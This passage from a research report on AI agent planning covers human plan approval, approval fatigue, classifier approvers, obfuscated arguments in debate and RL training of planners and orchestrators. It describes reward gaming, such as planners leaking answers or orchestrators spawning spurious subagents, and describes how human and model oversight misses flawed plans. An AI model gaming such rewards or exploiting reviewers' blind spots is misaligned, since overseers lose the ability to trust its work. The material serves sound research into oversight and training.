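Letting a planner gather information before it writes improves its plans, but it also lets it do some of the work before anyone has approved it. Magentic-UI's Orchestrator can search the web while drafting. On the Namibia question, it could therefore put Sam Nujoma's name in the plan, and the user would see no sign that the system had already done half the task.

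### Can people tell a sound plan from a flawed one?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 paid online participants. Each used an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, in a simulated environment. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. The four groups of participants differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the assistant's actions as it worked. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

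The researchers picked three tasks for which the model's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed, and they graded every plan from 1 to 5. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower.

Calibrated trust averaged about 0.50 in all four groups. Half the original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also score 0.50. The table compares the group that could change nothing with the group that could edit only the plan.

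| Task | Grade of the model's plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct outcomes, no editing | Average grade after editing | Correct outcomes after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% | 2.3 | 10% |
| Credit card repayment | 3 | 79% | 78% | 2.9 | 66% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% | 2.7 | 36% |
| Weekday alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 4.3 | 75% |
| Return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 4.6 | 92% |
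| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 4.7 | 3% |

Participants who could not change anything trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the correct ones 87%. The clearest failure was the currency task, where the model put both exchanges into one step. The assistant carries out only one action per step, so one of the exchanges never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet nearly nine in ten participants trusted the plan. He and colleagues think people were misled because the plans were well organised and covered most of the task's requirements.

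Editing improved some bad plans but made good ones worse. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The average plan grade rose for the currency task but fell for the TV repair and for all three tasks that had started with a perfect plan. The group that could edit only the plan got 47% of outcomes right, compared with 54% for the group that could change nothing, but this difference was not statistically significant. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating and lowered people's confidence in the plans. These results exclude four outliers who each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the harm could be a little worse in ordinary use.

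The measure in the table also has a problem. Participants said whether they expected a correct outcome, but the researchers compared their answers with the plan's grade. The credit card plan was graded 3 and still worked 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for Japan was graded 5 but almost never worked, because the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even someone who judged plans perfectly would have predicted that outcome badly. Participants who could correct the assistant's actions, but not its plan, got the Japan task right 23% of the time. He and colleagues concluded that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning.

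Their design may understate the value of plan approval in another way, because the tasks weren't the participants' own and they had no preferences or private knowledge to add. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, 12 people each tried Magentic-UI for an hour. Seven edited plans before execution to include personal preferences, and several found it easy to say what they wanted. But one admitted to being lenient with the plans because they lacked a clear picture of what the system could do, and three were disappointed when the system didn't take up their changes. The study was small, the system's own developers ran it, and they didn't measure whether the edits improved the plans. Together, the two studies suggest that approval works well for telling an agent what the user wants but much less well for finding its mistakes.

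He and colleagues suggest two ways to help reviewers. The interface could show the predicted action beside each step, which would have revealed that the currency plan led to only one exchange. Or the agent could do a trial run in simulation, so the person can inspect the result before deciding whether to change anything. Either would give the reviewer more to read. Some participants already found the plans too detailed, and five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI complained of wordy plans or steps that combined several ideas.

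### How often people say no

Plan approval can't improve a plan if people accept whatever they see. In early tests of Deep Research, Google's team saw nobody edit the plans. Users could already request changes by typing them, but the team added an edit button to draw attention to the option. The developers told Latent Space that "most people hit start" anyway, but they still valued the plan for helping users understand why they got the report they did.

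In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, the requests to run a command or change a file. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that users also approve them out of habit. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

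Users seem to treat plans differently from individual prompts. They reject 39% of plans, according to Hyrax, a website that reported on Anthropic's data. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. That is plausible, and the rejection rate is the best evidence so far that plan approval involves real decisions. But it doesn't measure how accurate those decisions are. A user who sends a plan back may be adding a preference rather than correcting an error. In the study by He and colleagues, participants changed many plans without improving them on average.

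Plans may also get more attention because there are fewer of them. In a test that Hyrax describes, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reviewers might well tire of plans too if an agent asked them to approve every small revision. Three people in the Magentic-UI study found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan when they had requested the change themselves.

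Anthropic teaches a workflow in which an engineer revises and approves an agent's plan, the agent makes the changes without asking about each one, and the engineer then reviews the finished work. Anthropic recommends this for routine, tightly specified jobs where mistakes would have limited consequences and tests already cover the code. Under these conditions, the plan matters less as a safeguard because the tests would catch many of the errors that the engineer missed.

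### Models as approvers

A model can also do the approving, and it doesn't get tired. In the test of dangerous commands, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier (a separate model that reviews actions) stopped 937, or 89%. The classifier's rate stayed the same however long the session ran. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they cover only dangerous commands, while an approver must also let safe ones through.

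However, the classifier evaluates actions, not plans. It is meant to block actions that go beyond the user's request, reach unfamiliar infrastructure, or appear to result from hostile text the agent has read. An agent could pass all these checks while following a poor plan.

Mozannar and colleagues came closer to testing a model as a reviewer of plans. They had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. This simulated user gave feedback on the plan, helped when the system got stuck, and supplied an answer if the system failed to give one. Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% of the questions correctly by itself. It answered 42.6% correctly when a stronger model, o4-mini, played the user, and 51.9% when GPT-4o played the user with extra information about each task, including a human-written plan.

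It isn't clear how much of the gain came from feedback on plans. When the simulated user had extra information, it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks and, despite careful prompting, revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks that the system finished itself. Still, the larger gain came from a reviewer that was no more capable than the planner but knew more. That fits the laptop charger example, where the user helps by knowing a relevant fact. The experiment doesn't show that a model with both the same abilities and the same information would improve a plan by checking it.

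A later section covers what happens when developers turn such approvals into a training reward.

### When nobody can find the wrong step

A careful reader could have found the mistake in the currency plan. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a worse case, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a decomposition is wrong but nobody can say where.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* is about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. In a recursive debate, one debater splits the question into subquestions and answers each of them. The other debater picks an answer to dispute, and they repeat the process on that subquestion until they reach one simple enough for the judge to settle. The method assumes that any argument for a false conclusion contains a false step, and that an honest opponent can point to it.

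This can fail, for example, if a debater falsely claims that 91 is prime. A composite number must have a factor other than 1 that is no larger than its square root, so the debater only needs to show that no number from 2 to 9 divides 91. The debater splits this into three claims: no factor from 2 to 4, none from 5 to 7, and none from 8 to 9. The second claim is false because 91 is 7 × 13, and anyone can find the error in seconds.

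Suppose the number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the search for a factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one of these claims is false. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, so the opponent knows there is an error. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The opponent can only guess which claim is false, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The debater doesn't know which one is false either.

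The judge can't just believe an opponent who says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. In this example the judge could ignore the debate and run the quick test, but most questions that need to be broken into parts have no quick test.

This limits what anyone can achieve by reviewing a plan one step at a time. Approving a plan also means accepting an implicit claim that its steps, done properly, will complete the task. Even a two-step plan can contain a hidden flaw, because a single step such as "check whether any known side effect rules out this drug" can turn into hundreds of smaller judgements after approval, and the reviewer never sees how the system divided them. An honest planner can also propose a flawed plan, since it may be unable to find the flaw itself. Nobody knows how many practical tasks resemble the prime number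 example, which depends on an unusually hard mathematical problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way to handle such arguments that doesn't require finding the false step. One debater, the prover, splits the question into subclaims as before. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. To win, the prover must then pick a subclaim and show that its probability is too high or too low.

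In the prime number example, an estimator that knows the number isn't prime could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 0.999. At those probabilities, one claim would be false on average, which is enough to undermine the conclusion. Not knowing which range contains the factor had protected the prover's bad argument, but under these rules the prover can't reply, because it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong without knowing the range.

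Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win such a debate with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes stability, meaning roughly that tiny changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the answer to the main question. The result is theoretical and concerns debaters trained to win, whereas Deep Research, Claude Code and Magentic-UI all show users a plan without estimating how likely each step is to be right.

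## The case for training a planner and an executor on task success

People who review an agent's plan can tell it what they want, but participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones. Another way to judge a plan is to carry it out and check the result. Some developers therefore assign planning and acting to separate modules in advance and train the planner on how the task turns out, so nobody has to approve each plan.

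Training on task success also doesn't require anyone to write correct plans for the model to copy. Datasets for training agents usually record the actions that completed a task but not the plan behind them, and a task may have many good plans. The developer needs only tasks and a way to check whether the system completed them.

Advocates also want the plan to stay readable. A separate planner has to write its plan as text for another module, so people can read it too, which they can't do with MuZero's internal states. Developers can also pair the same planner with a different executor.

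Finally, training on success favours plans that suit the executor. If the planner in the study by He and colleagues had been rewarded for results, training would have made plans like the flawed currency plan less likely.

Planning may not help a small model until the model has been trained. *HiPER* (2026) reports tests of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Before training, the model succeeded 8.3% of the time when prompted only to reason briefly before each action, and 2.9% of the time when told to plan and then execute. After training with PPO, the success rate of the version that planned was 13.1 percentage points higher than that of the version that didn't.

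### A good plan badly executed

Suppose the planner splits the Namibia question correctly, and the executor finds Sam Nujoma but names the wrong successor. The attempt scores 0. An attempt whose plan left out the successor also scores 0, so training penalises both plans equally. Training can also reward a poor plan if a capable executor completes the task despite it.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decision deserves credit or blame. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes it as the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models and says it gets worse as attempts become more complex.

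The shared score carries information about the plan on average. Suppose that with a given executor, good plans succeed half the time and poor plans one time in ten. In a large group with equal numbers of each, the average score is 0.3. A good plan gets an advantage of +0.7 when it succeeds and −0.3 when it fails, which averages +0.2, and a poor plan averages −0.2. Training therefore makes good plans more likely on average, but it also makes the half of them that fail less likely, and it needs many attempts. If the executor is training too, these success rates keep changing.

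The noise grows with the number of actions that share one score. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines agents that call tools such as a search engine. When an attempt ends in a wrong answer, every call in it gets the same negative advantage, including calls that worked. Models also retry more often in failed attempts, which may therefore contain several successful recoveries that training then discourages.

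Some developers accept this noise. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (2025) presents AgentFlow, which trains a planner inside the running system and gives each of the planner's turns the score of the whole attempt. AgentFlow's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose steadily during training, while a single model trained to use tools soon stopped improving. *NEWTON* (2026), which uses the same algorithm to plan video generation, cites AgentFlow's finding that fine-tuning the planner on expert examples lowered average accuracy by 19% compared with leaving it untrained, as a reason not to rely on imitation instead.

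Other work estimates the value of individual steps. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) does this with a critic, a model trained to predict success, and reports gains of up to 4.1 points in success rate. It still describes assigning credit reliably to intermediate actions as a central challenge, particularly for decisions made long before the final score.

### Measuring what a plan adds

If the executor doesn't change, a developer can run it with and without a plan and credit the planner with the difference. The Thinker and Solver system in the opening section used the same comparison. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a method called EAGLET. The EAGLET planner reads the task instruction and writes one plan, and the executor receives both.

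EAGLET's planner starts by imitating a stronger model:

1. DeepSeek-V3.1 receives a task and a record of the actions that completed it, and writes a plan to match.
2. Two executors attempt the task with and without this plan. Both are versions of the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only the expert has trained on these tasks. The other is a novice. Sharing a base model keeps differences such as memory length out of the comparison.
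3. The developers discard the plan if it makes either executor do worse.
4. The planner, another copy of the Llama model, trains on the plans that remain.

The planner then writes its own plans and learns from them through GRPO, while both executors stay frozen. For each executor, a plan earns

$$\hat R=\begin{cases}(1+\alpha)^{\,n-m} & \text{if } r_{\text{plan}}>r_{\text{none}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

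where $r_{\text{plan}}$ and $r_{\text{none}}$ are the degrees of task completion with and without the plan, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of steps taken with and without it, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A plan that turns a failure into a success and cuts the attempt from 12 steps to 10 earns $1.2^2 = 1.44$. The planner's reward is the sum for the two executors plus a point for correct formatting. Because the inequality is strict, a plan earns nothing from an executor that already completes the task alone, which directs the training towards tasks where a plan makes a difference.

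Si and colleagues tested the planner on ALFWorld, simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The average score out of 100 rose from 39.5 to 59.4 with the untrained Llama model as the executor, from 75.5 to 82.2 with GPT-4.1 and from 84.5 to 88.1 with GPT-5. The small planner also helped much stronger executors that were not used in its training, although it helped them less.

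They also removed parts of the method and measured the effect on ALFWorld, with GPT-4.1 as the executor.

| Source of the plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| No plan | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 planning for itself | 79.5 |
| Trained planner, reinforcement learning only | 77.0 |
| Trained planner, imitation only | 79.6 |
| Trained planner, rewarded for one executor's task completion | 81.5 |
| Full EAGLET | 84.0 |

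Reinforcement learning added 4.4 points to imitation. A plain success reward accounted for 1.9 of those points, and measuring the gain for two executors accounted for the other 2.5. Si and colleagues also report that EAGLET needed about 50 training iterations, compared with about 400 for GiGPO, a method that trains the acting model directly. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train EAGLET's expert executor with GiGPO.

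Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, combine the subtraction with a judgement of the plan's quality. In their system, TraceLift, the planner reasons about a coding or maths problem, and a frozen executor reads the reasoning and writes the final program or answer. The planner's reward is

$$\mathcal R=0.5\,V+0.5\,Q\,u$$

where $V$ is 1 if the executor's result is correct and 0 otherwise, $Q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, and $u$ is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, estimated from three tries each. Suppose the executor succeeds in all three tries with the reasoning but in only one without it, so $u$ is 0.67. If the result is correct, reasoning with a quality score of 0.9 earns 0.8, and reasoning with a score of 0.3 earns 0.6.

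A separate reward model supplies the quality score. Han and colleagues started with sound reasoning for 6,000 problems and planted errors in it to make flawed versions, such as a missing edge case or the wrong arithmetic operation. A language model graded both the sound and flawed versions on five qualities, and the reward model learned to predict the grades and to rank the sound reasoning above the flawed.

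The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four coding or four maths benchmarks.

| Model | Task | Untrained planner | Trained on correct results only | TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 46.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Code | 25.8 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Maths | 12.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 64.7 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
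| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 71.2 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

TraceLift beat training on correct results in all six comparisons. The largest gap was 4.5 points on maths, from training only a small add-on to the model's weights. It shrank to 1.8 points when Han and colleagues trained all the weights.

Their ablation on code somewhat supports the argument that plans should suit their executor. When they rewarded correct results and quality but left out $u$, accuracy was 51.6%, slightly below the 52.3% from rewarding correct results alone. Reasoning that the reward model scored highly evidently didn't always help the executor. The differences are small, though, and accuracy didn't improve steadily with better estimates of $u$. It was 53.2% with five tries per estimate, less than with three.

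Han and colleagues also had the trained Qwen2.5 planner answer the maths problems itself. It solved 70.2% of them, compared with 69.2% when it passed its reasoning to the executor. They take this as good news, since training for an executor hadn't damaged the planner's own ability. But it also means the executor added nothing on these problems, so the planner's "plan" was probably close to a full solution. The grading encourages such plans, because one of the five qualities graded for maths is the correctness of the calculations.

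For code, one of the five qualities is "non-leakage", meaning that the reasoning doesn't contain the finished program. It is meant to protect the planner's role, but it has little weight in the reward. If the five qualities counted equally, a planner that wrote out the whole program would lose at most about 0.1 in reward, while turning a failure into a success gains 0.5 from $V$ alone.

### Grading the planner on its own work

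Running an executor several times for every plan takes a lot of compute, and it still requires a way to check the result. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, leave the final answer out of the planner's reward. Their agent, built at Tencent's WeChat, has a planner that searches and runs code, and a summariser that writes an answer from what the planner found. They left the answer out because they didn't want to penalise the planner for a badly written summary of a good search, and because they had few business questions with verified answers.

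The method, called RLTR, uses a language model to judge several times whether the planner's tool calls are complete enough to answer the question. The reward is the share of "yes" verdicts, minus penalties for repeated or faulty calls, and a badly formatted attempt gets −1. Before this training, the planner learns to imitate the best attempts of a stronger model. The summariser is an ordinary model with no extra training.

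An 8-billion-parameter planner trained with RLTR scored 54.5% for judged completeness of tool use on hard business questions, compared with 44.4% for an agent trained end to end on its final answers. This comparison favours RLTR, which trains on nearly the same measure. A fairer test used 855 Chinese factual questions with known answers that two large models couldn't answer without tools. The RLTR planner, paired with an untrained summariser, got 51.6% right, and the end-to-end agent got 45.2%.

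Li and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with human labels of 925 attempts as correct or incorrect. Its verdicts on tool use matched the labels 74.6% of the time, and its verdicts on final answers matched 65.3%. Both rates leave a lot of room for error, and the judge that gave the rewards in training may have been less accurate, since it was a much smaller model. Still, judging whether a search was thorough seems easier than judging whether an unverified answer is right.

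RLTR trains a model that is closer to an investigator than a planner. The model chooses each tool call as it goes and never writes a plan that someone could approve beforehand, so it loses most of the advantage of a readable plan.

PilotRL, from Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, keeps a written plan and grades both modules. A single model plays both roles. As the planner, it lists the steps for a task, and as the executor, it takes the next action. After each action, the planner rewrites the remaining steps in light of what happened. Training goes through three stages:

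1. The model learns to follow plans written by DeepSeek-V3. Its reward combines correct format, how closely each action follows the plan, and whether it completes the task efficiently.
2. The model learns to write plans. A grade for the plan's correctness, ease of execution and standard format replaces the grade for following it.
3. Both roles train together on format and task completion only.

DeepSeek-V3 gives the grades and also simulates the environments in which the model acts. PilotRL's results therefore depend heavily on one model's judgement.

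PilotRL scored higher on average than reinforcement learning without an explicit plan across six game, household and navigation tasks. The average rose from 63.6 to 68.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 63.3 to 70.4 for Llama3.1-8B and from 67.0 to 69.8 for Qwen3-8B. PilotRL also scored higher with all three models on each of the two tasks that did not appear in training. Applying all the rewards at once lowered the overall average from 69.6 to 67.3. Lu and colleagues think the demands of planning and execution conflicted while the model was still bad at following plans.

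The PilotRL paper also argues for using one model for both roles. Separate planner and executor models averaged 65.7, 3.9 points below PilotRL, but they never went through the joint third stage of training. A single model that also skipped this stage averaged about 67.8, so only about half of the gap comes from sharing a model, and the rest from joint training.

The grades recorded during training give a rare view of how plans change once their quality is no longer rewarded. In the run with Llama3.1-8B, the plan-quality grade rose during the second stage, fell slightly when the third stage began and then rose again. Lu and colleagues suggest that the planner was adapting to what the executor could do. Plan quality, as DeepSeek-V3 judged it, held up through one epoch of training on results. But a planner could also get good grades for correctness and ease of execution by doing some of the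 executor's work, so role drift needs its own test.

### When the plan is the answer

Travel planning avoids part of the credit problem, because the plan is the final product and a program can check it. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. The itinerary must satisfy the user's explicit requests, such as a budget, and unstated common-sense rules, such as no overlapping journeys.

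They compared rewards with different amounts of detail. All of them give zero to an itinerary that isn't in the required format.

- The detailed reward adds partial credit for the share of each kind of rule satisfied, a bonus for satisfying every rule of one kind, and a bonus for satisfying everything.
- The category reward drops the partial credit.
- The final-only reward pays only when the itinerary satisfies every rule.
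- The curriculum starts with the detailed reward and moves through the other two.

An itinerary that satisfies every rule gets the highest possible score under all four reward designs. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that the designs have the same optimum, and that extra detail in the reward changes only how easily the model can learn. That holds for a perfect agent, but an imperfect one could score higher under the detailed reward by reliably satisfying most rules than by attempting a complete solution and risking failure.

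The experiments used Qwen3 models of two sizes, trained on only 180 travel requests, with five runs for each setting. The table gives the percentage of test itineraries that satisfied every rule after 500 training steps, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 39.9 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 8.0 |
| Category | 13.3 ± 23.2 | 44.1 ± 9.4 |
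| Final-only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14.1 |
| Curriculum | 27.1 ± 12.6 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |

All five runs of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model collapsed under the final-only reward, as did three of the five under the category reward. Before training, this model never produced a valid itinerary on the test set, so probably every attempt scored zero and GRPO had no differences in score to learn from. The larger model initially satisfied all the rules 0.6% of the time. Zhu and colleagues gave each request eight attempts, so at that rate one pass through the 180 requests would yield about nine successes, which was apparently enough to start learning. The larger model's four results are too close to tell apart.

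With longer training on the detailed reward, the two models reached 56.4% and 56.9%, compared with 21.2% for GPT-5. The smaller one used 3.5 times less computation to reach 90% of the larger one's peak. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a system that passes the constraints to a formal solver had already reached 93.9%. Their result is therefore about how to train agents, and developers with a solver have a better way to plan a trip.

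The detailed reward helps because someone has already written down what makes an itinerary good. For most plans, such as a list of research questions, nobody has a complete set of rules that a program can check.

### When splitting the reward helps

Developers can also divide an attempt's score among the skills it required. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two ScienceWorld attempts that both score 0.4. In one, the agent fails to gather everything it needs for an experiment, and in the other, it gathers the right items but misinterprets the result. GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage and applies it to every word, so it can't credit the careful gathering separately from the faulty interpretation.

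Their method starts with a fixed list of subtasks that people write for each benchmark, each with a weight. For HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions similar to the Namibia one, the list is planning the search (0.25), extracting evidence (0.30), adapting the search (0.30) and grounding the answer in the evidence (0.15). After each attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on every subtask and names the turn that decided each one. If attempt $i$ has score $R_i$ and grade $g_{i,k}$ on subtask $k$, the subtask's share of the score is

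$$r_{i,k}=R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}$$

The method then subtracts the group's average share for that subtask and concentrates the credit around the decisive turn. Suppose the two ScienceWorld attempts were the only ones in the group and had only two subtasks, gathering and interpretation. The first attempt is graded 1 on gathering and 5 on interpretation, and the second is graded 5 and 1. The second attempt would get 0.4 for gathering and 0 for interpretation. The average for each subtask is 0.2, so its advantages would be +0.2 and −0.2, whereas GRPO would give it an advantage of zero. The shares always add up to the score, so the model can't increase its reward by grading itself generously.

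The formula can separate planning skill from execution skill only in attempts that earned some reward, because a score of zero leaves nothing to divide. If the executor gives the wrong successor to Sam Nujoma, the good plan gets a share of zero, and training still penalises it whenever other attempts in the group succeeded.

Terzolo and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on four benchmarks. The table compares their method with plain GRPO.

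| Benchmark | Average turns | Change in reward | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 5 | +1.9% ± 5.1% | +126% |
| DeepResearch (long research reports) | 8 | +0.7% ± 1.7% | +64% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 10 | +11.7% ± 3.8% | +139% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 38 | +26.7% ± 4.8% | −11% |

Splitting the reward helped when subtasks often had different outcomes within one attempt and their decisive turns were far apart. On HotpotQA, which is closest to the planner–executor example in this report, it more than doubled training time with no clear benefit. Training on ScienceWorld was faster even with the extra grading, because the method replaces some full attempts with retries that start partway through a failed one.

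Plain GRPO didn't have those retries, so some of the gain may come from them. The uncertainty ranges cover only the choice of test examples, so another training run could give a different result. The subtask lists took several revisions for each benchmark. Terzolo and colleagues recommend listing stages of the work, because when the lists used general skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the model tended to name the same turn for all of them.

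They also suggest watching how often the subtasks' advantages have opposite signs. If this frequency falls while the reward keeps rising, the model may have settled on a strategy that depends on one skill, in which case the approved list no longer describes separate kinds of work. Few other training measurements would reveal this problem to developers.

### What the rewards measure about the plan

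| System | Trained | Frozen | What determines the reward | Measure of whether the plan is still a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLET | Planner | Expert and novice executors | Gain in task completion, number of steps, format | None in the reward; GPT-4.1 later compared plans for correctness, ease of following and standard form |
| PilotRL | One model in both roles | Nothing | Format, following the plan, plan quality and task result; only format and result in the last stage | Plan-quality grade, which does not cover the division of work |
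| TraceLift | Planner | Executor | Correct result, and quality multiplied by the gain for the executor | A leakage grade for code; none for maths |
| Planner-R1 | The whole agent | Nothing | Rules that the finished itinerary satisfies | Format check; the plan is the final product |
| RLTR | Planner that calls tools | Summariser | Completeness of tool use, with penalties for repeated and faulty calls | Completeness grade; there is no written plan |

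Most of these measures would accept a planner that does the executor's job. A subquestion that gives away an answer the executor should find, such as "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", would probably score well with PilotRL's judge, and EAGLET's formula would reward it if the planner knew the name.

In practice, EAGLET's planner has less opportunity to solve the task itself, because it gets only the task instruction and writes its plan before the executor has explored anything. For a household task, it can suggest where to look for a cup, but it hasn't observed which cupboard the cup is in. TraceLift's planner is given the whole maths problem, so nothing prevents it from working out the answer. Limiting the information a planner has before it writes may therefore do more than the reward to keep it from doing the executor's work.

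## The case for letting results shape the structure itself

EAGLET, TraceLift and RLTR each train a planner inside a structure that developers fixed in advance, in which one module prepares the work and another finishes it. Some developers also use training to determine how many agents there are, what each one does and in what order they work. A model called the orchestrator chooses these for each task and directs the other agents, called subagents.

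The broadest argument for letting results shape a system's structure comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. He found a similar history in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, overtook those programs. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had found the losing approach satisfying.

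A hand-written decomposition is built-in understanding of this kind. A five-step recipe written for a weak model may limit the next model, which could do three of the steps at once and would lose information at every unnecessary handover. The best split also depends on the tools, the time limit and how much text a model can hold in its working context, all of which keep changing. A learned structure can adapt through more training. Elicit's history partly supports this argument, since the company dropped its fixed workflow to gain the flexibility of newer models.

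The case is stronger for systems with many agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that made the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Nobody could sensibly write 10,000 job descriptions by hand or approve them one at a time.

But Sutton's lesson is about performance, so it doesn't address Ought's objection that the parts lose their meaning. It also concerns the long run, so it doesn't settle whether a learned structure beats a good recipe with today's models and budgets. Nor does it specify what the system learns from. In the best-known system of this type, a score for good results was not enough to produce the structure its developers wanted.

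### Kimi K2.5 and serial collapse

Kimi K2.5 is an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes Agent Swarm, a mode in which an orchestrator creates subagents that work in parallel. According to Moonshot's product site, Kimi, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and take 1,500 coordinated steps, with no predefined roles or hand-written workflow.

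During training, the orchestrator receives a task and tools for creating subagents and giving them subtasks. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator receives their outputs as it would search results, and training changes only the orchestrator's weights. Moonshot froze the subagents because of the credit assignment problem and because it expected training to be unstable if everything changed at once. It started with small subagents to save computing power and switched to larger ones later.

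The reward has three terms:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the quality of the final result. Moonshot added the first term because of a failure it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself.

To see how this can happen, suppose the orchestrator solves 40% of tasks alone, 25% when it delegates clumsily and 60% when it delegates well (the numbers are invented). Early in training, nearly all its delegation is clumsy, so attempts that delegate score below average and training makes them rarer. Soon the orchestrator delegates too rarely to get better at it, and it never reaches the 60% success rate. Moonshot describes serial collapse as a local optimum, meaning that any small change lowers the score even though a larger change would raise it.

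The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, so that it keeps trying to use them. But the orchestrator can cheat by creating many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete. The orchestrator could presumably exploit that too, by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights on both terms, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero, so the final stage of training rewards only the result.

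Moonshot also changed how it counts effort. It limits the number of critical steps, which measure the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence:

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

Here $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and the second term counts only the steps of the slowest subagent in that stage. Suppose a task requires reading three documents, at ten steps each. One agent needs 30 steps. An orchestrator that spends one step creating three subagents and one step writing the answer needs 1 + 10 + 1 = 12. If it gives two of the documents to the same subagent, the total is 22. Adding ten subagents that repeat the reading would not bring the total below 12.

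Finally, the developers wrote training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as wide searches across many independent sources. They never instructed the model in the prompts to work in parallel, but doing so gave it an advantage on these tasks.

Supporters of learned structure can reply that the extra rewards helped the orchestrator explore, that Moonshot later removed them, and that accuracy and parallelism rose together in its training curves. This is a fair point about the final stage, but the step limit and the choice of tasks favoured parallel work even without a bonus. The curves therefore don't show what the orchestrator would have done if Moonshot had scored it only on correct answers from the start.

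*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey that uses K2.5 as its main worked example, warns that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the training, including tests that remove one component at a time. The survey describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for speed-up over working serially, while Moonshot labels it an "instantiation reward". The difference matters because an orchestrator can easily inflate a count of subagents, but a measured speed-up is harder to fake.

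Moonshot's own results show gains on three sets of search and research tasks.

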